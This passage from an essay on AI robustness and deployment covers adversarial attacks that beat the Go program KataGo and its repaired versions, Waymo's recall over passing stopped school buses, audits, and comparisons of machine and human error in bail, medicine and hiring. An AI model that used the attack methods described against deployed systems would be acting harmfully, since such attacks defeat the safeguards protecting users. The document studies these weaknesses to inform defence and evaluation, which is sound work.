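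They also found a very different attack. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one in return. A rule against repeating earlier board positions prevents the capture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule and had information about which moves were forbidden, but it still made the mistake. In February 2024 the developers added examples of both attacks to the training games, but another attacker beat the updated program.

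The researchers then trained an attacker against KataGo, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the latest attacker, a far larger share than its developers had used. The final program beat all the attackers it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, but it still often lost to new ones.

KataGo's neural network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so one theory was that it could not evaluate large rings properly. Finally, Tseng and colleagues built a program around a different kind of network, a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals but had the same weakness.

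The new attackers won this often against each defence:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
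| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from several attackers, so they don't show how one attacker's win rate changes as the program searches more positions. For example, the attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when that program searched 4,096 positions.

With the defences, attackers won less often than against the original program, and some attacks nearly stopped working when the program had more time to search. But new attacks still took only a fraction of the computing power used to train their targets. The one that exploited KataGo's gift of two stones took 6%, and the attacker that won 42% of games against the nine-round program took 26%.

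The attacks that worked best were mostly variations on the ring, with different stones inside or around it. A human player would find these differences minor and defend the same way. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise the examples it practised on, without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured. This is a serious problem for anyone who tests a repair by repeating the original failure, since KataGo would have passed that test every time.

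Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of repair. Training a program against a known attack took fairly little computing power, so a program that had seen enough different attacks might become safe. Over their nine rounds, though, training attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. The researchers suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, training programs against more varied opponents, and using defences that keep adjusting during an attack. Defences for language models have the same weakness, and several that stopped known attacks failed once attackers adapted to them.

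### Waymo and the school buses

A repair can also have problems when no one is trying to defeat it. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing its stop signals. A child may be crossing the road in front of it.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving so many miles that the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

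The Austin school district had evidence that Waymo's driverless cars were illegally passing its school buses. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a letter to Waymo, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). During one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

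Waymo explained the behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The company had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to clear the way.

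This feature already existed, but according to Waymo, the trouble began with the August 20 release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The new predictions made the software treat the car as an obstacle when the car should have stayed where it was. An improvement to one part of the system had made a courtesy feature in another part dangerous. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that failures that arise between components make it hard to know whether testing a component by itself is enough.

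Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On October 30 a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17, after validation it described as successful.

Five of the 19 passes in Austin happened after November 5, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It owned all of them and had already updated them, so nobody had to bring in a car. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations.

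In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. Such a test was too limited to show that the cars would stop reliably on the road. Even if they had approached a bus 200 times, which is a generous guess, and stopped correctly every time, by the rule of three the test would have excluded only failure rates above 1.5%. A parking lot also has none of the surrounding traffic whose movements the software has to predict.

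By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, gave a preliminary account of one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12 a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant, a person who can advise the cars from a distance, a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

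This failure had the same result for the children at the bus stop as the one in the recall report, but the NTSB describes a different immediate cause. The car had stopped correctly and asked for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. A better rule about blocking priority vehicles would not have prevented this failure.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. It opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

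"Most incidents came after the fix" may sound worse than it is, because the period after the fix was much longer. Waymo's cars used the faulty release widely for about two months, and almost a year then passed before the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly number had fallen from ten to three.

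Judging the software fix requires comparing the number of failures per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after it. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. But the regulator treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't work out the rate. NHTSA's query is also not a finding that the fix failed.

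Waymo's reply has gaps too. A car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation, and the months since March include the summer holidays. Still, a long period without citations would be real evidence in a city where every school bus has cameras. The company's safety chief has said that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week (Education Week, 2026). If they had 8,000 encounters in a month without a citation, and citations caught every violation, the failure rate would probably be below one in 2,600.

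On the public evidence, Waymo's fix may have only reduced the problem, or it may have removed one fault while others kept causing the same behaviour. The violations continued after the company had found a cause, tested a repair and installed it on every car. Nobody would have learned of them from the cars' overall crash record, however good it was.

### What works, and for which weaknesses

The most dependable remedy is to keep a system out of situations it handles badly. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defines this to include limits on place, environment and time of day. Waymo's cars already operate under such limits. The Austin school district asked Waymo to also keep them off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would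 obey the law.

Stopping the cars during those hours, as the district requested, would have prevented violations at those times whatever their cause, including the remote assistant's mistake, without anyone having to understand the software first. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop at those times. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the company refused the district's request. Agreeing would have left its cars idle for more than eight hours each school day.

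Narrower limits work only if someone can tell in advance which cases fall outside them. An operator needs only a clock to keep cars off the road during the school run, and an agency could easily send every claim with two paydays to a caseworker. It is harder to keep a medical chatbot away from asthma attacks that are about to become dangerous, because the chatbot is bad at recognising them.

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee for a smaller part of the system. Engineers prove mathematically that a property holds for every input within a defined range, instead of trying examples. For the part of the benefit software that compares wages with the limit, an engineer could try to prove that two people with the same annual wage always get the same answer, regardless of when they are paid. The proof would fail and produce a counterexample with two paydays in one month. The engineer might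 never have thought of that case, but she would still have had to think of the property to prove.

Engineers might prove that the part of a car's software that chooses its movements never makes the car drive on while another part reports an active school bus. This would rule out the behaviour in Waymo's recall report, as long as that other part is correct about the bus. It wouldn't cover the incident of January 12, when the car moved because a person had said there was no such bus, or show that the cameras recognise every bus in rain or low sun. There is no short mathematical definition of what a school bus looks like, so proofs suit small components with exact rules better than whole systems that interpret the world. Owotogbe and colleagues add that verification can take a lot of computing power.

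Independent audits can find weaknesses that developers miss or prefer not to publicise, as outside tests of Epic's first sepsis alarm did. The Austin school district in effect audited Waymo with its bus cameras, and without them the public would have known much less about the violations. The district counted 19 violations, while Waymo's recall report listed 12 citations, though the two figures don't cover quite the same thing.

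An auditor needs a precise claim to test, such as "The car stays stopped in at least 99.9% of encounters with an active school bus, by day and in dry weather," rather than "The system is robust." By the rule of three, she would need about 3,000 such encounters without a failure to support the claim. That result would not show how the car behaves in rain.

What auditors can find also depends on their access to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between auditors who can only put questions to a system, those who can inspect its internal workings, and those who can also see the developer's documents and test results. They reviewed 74 studies, drew up a list of 43 requirements for such audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. More than 80% of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit, so we don't yet know whether using it helps auditors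 find faults. The researchers also warn that results go out of date when the system or its surroundings change. An audit of Waymo's cars in July 2025 would have covered software that the company replaced in August.

### The trouble with the strictest version

Kalra and Paddock concluded that even with simulations and other methods besides road testing, it may be impossible to establish that driverless cars are safe before the public uses them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) similarly warned that nobody may be able to measure their safety accurately until a great many are on the road. If some serious weaknesses appear only in use, the strictest case for waiting fails, because it forbids the use developers need to find them all.

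Someone who holds this view can accept that it amounts to a ban and defend it as one. But if testing can never be complete, it is misleading to tell developers they may go ahead once they have finished testing.

The other option is to use the system in a way that puts nobody at risk. An agency can run its benefit software silently for a year while caseworkers make all the decisions, then review every claim on which the software and the caseworkers disagreed. This would reveal the two-payday fault without leaving anyone unable to pay her rent, provided the caseworkers got those claims right. The test works because the software's answer doesn't change what the claimant earns or when her employer pays her. In a car, however, a silent program can't show how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted to its driving.

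For cars, then, the last stage of testing exposes the public to some risk. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. This may well be the best policy available, but it does not meet the strictest version of waiting, because a child at a bus stop runs the same risk whether the company calls the drive a test or a service. It does fit the moderate version. Waymo's record suggests that, under that version, regulators would also have to count failures separately for situations such as stopped school buses, and developers would have to repeat at least some of the tests after every significant update.

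## Do human decision-makers do any better?

When an agency refuses to let a machine make a decision, a person usually makes it instead, and people also get some cases wrong. Suppose the welfare agency's caseworkers decide 3% of claims wrongly. In a month with 10,000 claims, they make 300 mistakes, while the software makes 100. If the agency keeps the software switched off until it is perfect, it will make 200 more wrong decisions every month. Like the woman with two paydays, the people who receive those decisions did not choose their risk.

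The strongest form of the human-fallibility reply is that even though machines have critical weaknesses, keeping a machine out of use also harms people. An agency deciding whether to use one therefore has to count both the people harmed by the machine and those harmed by its absence. Sometimes people even fail in the same situations as the machine. When a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

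The reply depends on evidence that people do worse, and that evidence is much better in some fields than in others.

### Woods on robophobia

Woods argues that people routinely prefer a human who does a job worse to a machine that does it better, a bias he calls robophobia. People expect near-perfect performance from machines and demand explanations from them that they don't demand from each other. They also blame machines more and lose trust in them more easily. In a survey he cites, judges assigned more responsibility to self-driving cars than to human-driven ones for the same conduct, and awarded the victims more money. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who trusted an algorithm lost almost all faith in it once they saw it make a mistake, but they did not react this way to human mistakes.

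Many of Woods's examples come from medicine. In the studies he cites, patients were willing to pay significantly more for a human provider, and preferred one even when researchers told them the human was less effective. In a 2018 survey of over 2,000 patients, only 36% said they would consent to robot-assisted surgery, which he says is safer than traditional surgery. Lawyers behave similarly. Software can search large sets of documents for evidence faster and more thoroughly than people can, and courts accept the results, but only 31.1% of lawyers in one survey used it in all or most of their cases.

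Woods finds the same bias in public policy. In 2020 California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessments, after opponents warned of racially biased algorithms. Amazon kept its human screeners but gave up an experimental hiring program that, Reuters reported in 2018, had favoured men for engineering jobs. Woods notes that none of the news coverage offered evidence that the program was worse than the recruiters. He also criticises the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, because such weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do when they are tired, upset or afraid for their lives.

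These examples vary in strength. The patient studies are good evidence of bias because the patients knew that the machine was better and still chose the human. Nobody published a comparison in the Amazon case, so we don't know whether the company gave up a better method or a worse one. The argument for autonomous weapons depends on what they may one day do.

Woods's main example from the roads compares numbers of deaths without accounting for miles driven. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area, and Arizona's governor shut the programme down. Woods contrasts this with the 1,010 people who died that year in Arizona crashes involving human drivers, which prompted no special announcement. But those drivers covered vastly more miles. At the national rate in the RAND report, people drive about 92 million miles for each road death, and even Waymo's driverless cars did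 not reach 100 million miles until 2025. One death in a small test fleet was therefore a bad sign, and the governor had some reason to react.

Woods also cites Tesla's reports of one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, compared with one crash for every 492,000 miles nationally. The Tesla rate is about seven times lower, but it measures the safety of a human and a machine together, because each car had a person at the wheel who could take over. Tesla and the national regulator may also count different events as crashes, and the comparison doesn't adjust for where people used the features.

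Woods is right that the important question is whether a machine does better than the current method. Some of his own examples show how easily people can get the comparison wrong.

### Do experts agree with themselves?

In the 1950s Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what patients would do. In clinical prediction, doctors rely on their training and intuition, and in statistical prediction they rely on a formula or a table. Meehl argued that the statistical method was better, and according to Woods, large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have since confirmed this in a range of fields. Most doctors continued to trust their intuition.

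A simple formula can beat an expert partly because it gives the same answer to the same case every time. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* is a satire that treats human judgement as a risky new technology awaiting approval, but it cites real research. When software programmers estimated how long the same project would take, their estimates differed by a median of 71%. In one study, pathologists unknowingly rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.63. This means a pathologist's first rating accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the second (0.63² ≈ 0.40).

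A patient's diagnosis therefore depends partly on luck, though a second opinion will often catch this kind of random error.

Some kinds of AI also lack the consistency of formulas. Behavioral Scientist assumes that an algorithm gives the same decision each time, which is true of the benefit software but often not of language models. In the tests by Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, models that received the same medical question twice gave matching answers only 76.2% of the time. Replacing an inconsistent doctor with a chatbot may therefore not make decisions any more consistent.

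People are also less transparent than they seem. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. He showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left, which the right half controls. The left half, which controls most speech, had not seen the snow, but the patient readily explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

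Most people have not had this operation, but the satire cites other experiments in which people made up reasons for judgements that researchers had influenced through hypnosis. These results weaken the demand that a machine should explain itself as a human would, because the human's explanation may be false. But even a false explanation can be useful. If a caseworker tells a claimant that she earned too much in March, the claimant can check her payslips and challenge the decision, even if that wasn't the caseworker's real reason.

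### Judges and bail in New York

In one American case, a judge set bail for Keith White at $7,500. He couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes the case and notes that even a few days in jail can lead to someone losing their job, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. A judge who sets bail is predicting whether the defendant will come to court and stay out of trouble.

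Researchers have struggled to measure how well judges predict. Suppose a judge releases a defendant who seems likely to miss court and jails another who seems likely to appear. She may have misjudged the risks, but she may also be deliberately lenient with young people, or have heard something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, found a way to allow for both possibilities. They studied the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, 243,118 in total. They trained a program on defendants whom other judges had released, then used it to sort the 25 judges' defendants into ten groups by predicted risk of missing court. They counted how many of the defendants each judge released missed court, and used the decisions of more lenient judges to work out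 the highest share of the jailed defendants who could have missed court if released.

They then looked for choices that a judge who predicted accurately could not have made. Suppose a judge releases one group of young defendants, of whom 35% miss court, and jails another group of the same age and race, of whom at most 25% would have missed court if released. Leniency towards the young can't explain this, because both groups are young, and neither can private information, because the 25% limit holds whatever the judge learned in court.

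At least five of the 25 judges failed this test. They responded too little to differences in defendants' risk that were visible in the file. Rambachan and Ludwig also calculated what would have happened if a statistical rule had replaced these judges. The rule did at least as well as the judges over a range of assumptions about how bad a missed court date is compared with time in jail. The researchers call this a thought exercise and expect such tools to assist judges, not replace them.

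The 20% is a minimum, because the test allows for anything a judge might have known, so she could make many prediction mistakes and still pass. However, the result depends on an assumption about which characteristics judges care about for their own sake. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several, including race, age and whether the charge was a felony. But if judges were reluctant to jail married defendants, for example, and these defendants were also more likely to miss court, a preference could be misclassified as an error. New York also reformed its bail system in 2019, so the results may not apply to judges there today.

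Other evidence suggests that judges often do worse when they overrule an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations.

But machines are not always much more accurate than people. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Dressel and Farid asked 400 online participants, who had little or no experience of criminal justice, whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS, a commercial program that gives judges risk scores, was right 65% of the time, so both were wrong about more than a third of the defendants.

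### The outcomes that nobody observes

Nobody can know whether Keith White would have come to court on his own, because he was in jail. The same is true of every defendant a judge detains, which makes it easy to get comparisons between judges and machines wrong.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and jails 300. Of the 700, 105 miss court. A program would also release 700, but it would exchange 100 people, jailing 100 whom the judge released and releasing 100 whom she jailed. Court records show that 40 of the first hundred missed court, so the program would have prevented those 40. But the second hundred spent the time in jail, and the result depends on what they would have done:

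| Of the 100 the judge jailed, number who would have missed court | Missed court dates with the program | Missed court dates with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75 | 105 |
| 40 | 105 | 105 |
| 60 | 125 | 105 |

It would be careless to choose the first row, because the defendants the judge released may tell us little about the ones she jailed. The program predicts that 10 of these 100 defendants would miss court because 10% of the released defendants who look just like them on paper did. But the judge may have had a reason to jail these 100 and release the others. Perhaps several of the 100 told her that they planned to leave the state. In that case, the program could be worse than she is while appearing much better.

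Court records don't show whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released, which makes it hard to compare a judge's decisions with a program's. Courts can help to solve this problem by assigning cases more or less at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of them miss court. A more lenient judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000, and 130 miss court. The stricter judge therefore jails 100 more people and prevents 25 missed court dates. Suppose a program instead chooses which 100 of the lenient judge's 800 to jail. Because all 800 were released, the records show who missed court, and the analyst doesn't have to guess. If 44 of the 100 people the program rates as riskiest missed court, jailing them would have prevented 44 missed dates, compared with the stricter judge's 25.

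When economists made this comparison with New York's bail records, the advantage was about as large as in the example. They found that stricter judges could have achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in crime, without jailing more people than they did, if they had chosen the additional people to jail by predicted risk. The economists also calculated that if a program ranked every defendant from scratch, crime would fall by between 14.4% and 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. They gave a range because some outcomes were missing, and the lower figure in effect assumes that everyone the judges jailed would have committed a crime. The program still does better than the judges under that assumption, which makes this some of the best evidence for the human-fallibility reply.

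Similarly, a bank learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. Unless someone assigned these cases at random or accepted some applicants by lottery, a claim that a machine chooses better than people may be only a guess.

Missing outcomes also hide human mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then misses court, the error goes on record, but if she jails someone who would have appeared, nobody finds out. Judges, loan officers and recruiters may therefore seem more accurate than they are, and their wrongful refusals are the mistakes people are least likely to notice.

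### Doctors, on paper and at the bedside

Woods cites studies in which machines were better than doctors at detecting skin cancer, sorting patients by urgency and identifying treatments. In one, an algorithm found diseases that doctors had missed on the X-rays of patients from underserved groups. These are well-defined tasks, and a machine that reads X-rays better than a doctor won't necessarily be better at deciding what to do about the patient.

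Language models can attempt a whole consultation, which makes them harder to compare with doctors. Many tests use written cases, in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter and stated them clearly. A doctor with a real patient has to find those facts by asking questions, examining the patient and noticing what the patient has left out. Written cases skip most of this work, so they are weak evidence of whether a doctor or a model would do it better.

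Researchers also need a right answer to compare decisions against, and they often use doctors' judgments. In the paediatric triage results, for example, ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians more often than nurses did. But this can't show whether the model is better or worse than the physicians, because every disagreement with them counts as the model's mistake.

Suppose physicians answer a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a model does so 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

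0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

If the physicians' answers are the standard, the physicians score 100% and the model scores 86%, even though the model is right more often. To compare them fairly, researchers have to judge both by something else, such as what later happened to the patients.

The studies of Epic's sepsis alarm used real patients' outcomes. They measured how well the alarm predicted sepsis, but not how many cases doctors would have caught without it. To support the reply that humans do no better, a study would need to follow real patients and compare the machine with the doctors who would otherwise treat them.

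### Waymo's crash record

The roads provide a much more direct comparison, because police and regulators record crashes by both kinds of driver. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. They cover all crashes, whoever was at fault:

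| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |

The crash counts here are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports. With different luck, the three crashes might have been one or six. By the usual 95% standard, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine for the same distance. Even nine would be about 85% fewer than 58, so luck is not a plausible explanation for Waymo's advantage.

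The comparison also depends on how Waymo calculated the human crash rate. Its researchers started with police crash records and estimates of how many miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Because human crash rates vary a lot even within a city, they gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The resulting figures are averages for the same areas rather than records of the same trips, although Quartz describes the human drivers as having travelled "identical routes".

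For a fair comparison, the researchers also had to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes for human drivers, because Waymo counts a crash whenever one of its cars is in it. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. Nationally there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

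People don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones to the regulator. NHTSA estimates that 32% of human crashes with injuries go unreported, and Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo didn't correct the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything probably favours the human drivers.

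Critics point out that most of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and call for more independent evaluations. Waymo's researchers have published their method and results in peer-reviewed journals, including a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles. The crash reports are also public, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. This makes a biased analysis easier to catch, though outsiders still rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

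Another criticism is that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The figures don't cover country lanes or freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Crashes are also more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. Some of its cars are empty on the way to a passenger, so there are fewer people to injure. That probably explains little of the difference, since airbag deployments are down just as much, and a Waymo car's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

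The size of the advantage also depends on the type of crash. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, including those in which another driver hit the Waymo car. Crash records also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

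Deaths are still too rare to compare. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall slightly short of the 275 million required by the RAND calculation. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough, and counts deaths together with serious injuries instead. It has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistic the company's own simulation is.

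### Which human should the machine have to beat?

The average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose sober drivers have one crash per million miles and drunk drivers have 20, and drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles. The average rate is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38 crashes per million miles

A self-driving car with 1.2 crashes per million miles crashes less often than the average driver but 20% more often than a sober one, so whether it makes the roads safer depends on whom it replaces. It prevents many crashes if it takes people home from bars who would otherwise have driven themselves, but it causes more if it replaces sober taxi drivers.

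Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but it can't calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. There is also no public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers, whom its cars most directly replace. These gaps probably don't change the result for serious injuries, because Waymo's advantage is so large. Impaired and distracted drivers would have to cause about 55 of the 58 expected serious crashes for the remaining drivers to do as well as Waymo. The age of the cars also makes little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

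Most machines don't have such a large advantage, so it matters more which human they are compared with. A program that is better than the average family doctor at recognising skin cancer may be worse than a dermatologist, which matters to a patient who could see one. Judges differ too. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, but the rest did not.

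### How far the reply goes

Comparing machines with people defeats the demand that a machine be perfect. If a welfare agency rejects software that makes 100 mistakes because it makes any, and leaves the work to caseworkers who make 300, it is not protecting claimants. The strictest version of the case for waiting depends on this demand, which is also impossible to satisfy through testing.

But human mistakes don't show that any particular machine makes fewer. That requires comparing people and the machine on the actual task, using the kinds of cases the machine will handle and outcomes that can be observed for both. Waymo has done this for injuries on the city streets where it drives, and economists have done it for bail decisions in New York before 2014. A chatbot's exam results don't show whether it makes fewer mistakes than a person when a patient describes her symptoms in her own words.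 Defending machines by pointing to human mistakes also assumes that a mistake is equally bad whether a person or a machine makes it, which many people dispute.

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it only looks at averages. Suppose caseworkers make mistakes at the same rate on all kinds of claims. They get about 97 of the 100 claims with two paydays right, while the software gets all 100 wrong and every other claim right. If an agency compares only the averages, it will give every claim to the software, resulting in 100 mistakes. If it compares results for each kind of claim, it can send those 100 claims to caseworkers and the rest to the software, resulting in about three mistakes.

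## Is the same error rate equally bad in a machine?

Suppose the welfare agency finds that its software and its caseworkers both get 3% of claims wrong. The software is faster and cheaper, so an official who accepts the human-fallibility reply would switch it on. But she can't infer equal harm from equal error rates, because harm also depends on whether the same people suffer the mistakes repeatedly, how long the mistakes go on before someone stops them, whether a fraudster can cause them at will, and what a claimant can do about a mistake in her case.

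### Ten employers and one screening program

If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same program with that error rate, and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in ten.

These are correlated errors, meaning mistakes that fall on the same people or cases together because many decisions come from one system or from similar ones. If 10,000 qualified people apply to all ten employers, the two arrangements produce the same number of mistakes but distribute them very differently:

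| | Ten independent recruiters | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants with at least one | about 6,500 | 1,000 |
| Applicants whom all ten reject | almost certainly none | 1,000 |

Correlated errors do more harm than independent ones when a person needs only one success among many attempts. Someone looking for a job, a loan or a flat is hurt far more by the tenth rejection than by the first. But correlated errors do less harm when a single mistake is enough to cause all the damage. Suppose ten agencies each keep a fraud list that wrongly includes 1,000 of the same 10,000 people, and a wrongful entry on any one list is enough to ruin someone. Independent mistakes would ruin about 6,500 people, while shared mistakes would ruin only 1,000.

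Employers can lose from sharing a program too, even a good one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this with a mathematical model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. A small invented example gives the idea. One strong candidate and two weak ones apply to two firms, each firm hires one person, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. The firms can use their own recruiters, who judge independently, or the same software:

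| Place given to the strong candidate | Each recruiter | Software |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 5% |
| Last | 20% | 25% |

For a firm hiring alone, the software is clearly better, because it picks the strong candidate 70% of the time. But if both firms use it, they hire the top two names on the same list, and the strong candidate gets a job 75% of the time. If both use recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the strong candidate half the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter compares the strong candidate with one remaining weak one, and prefers the strong one 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%). The strong candidate therefore gets a job in

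0.50 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 82.5%

of cases. The second recruiter catches some of the first one's mistakes, which a second copy of the software can't do.

But neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter alone. When both use the software, each hires the strong candidate 37.5% of the time. A firm that returned to its recruiter while the other kept the software would hire her only 34.75% of the time. Each firm therefore keeps the software, even though they would hire her more often if both used recruiters. Sharing software doesn't always lead to worse hiring. If the software ranked the strong candidate second 20% of the time instead of 5%, one of the two firms would hire her 90% of the time, which is more often than with recruiters.

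If all ten employers reject someone because she lacks a licence that the job requires, they have a reason and do not wrong her. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that even an arbitrary rejection by one employer is not usually a moral problem, since the applicant can try elsewhere. It becomes a moral problem when the same arbitrary rule shuts her out of a broad range of opportunities, because so large a loss needs a justification, and nobody can give her one.

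They suggest adding some randomness as a remedy. Suppose each employer that uses the shared program also interviews a random tenth of the people it rejects, and always recognises a qualified applicant in an interview. The chance that all ten employers turn a qualified applicant away then drops from 10% to about 3.5% (0.1 × 0.9¹⁰). The drawback is that employers also interview more unqualified people. The inconsistency of language models, which seemed to be simply a defect in a medical adviser, might have a similar benefit in hiring.

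Using programs from different companies could also help. If three programs made independent mistakes, the chance of ten rejections would be one in 1,000. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to test whether their mistakes are independent. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. If one leading model underrates an applicant, its competitors may therefore do so too.

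The one-in-ten figure is still a worst case, because real employers want different things and set different cut-offs, and human recruiters are never fully independent of one another either.

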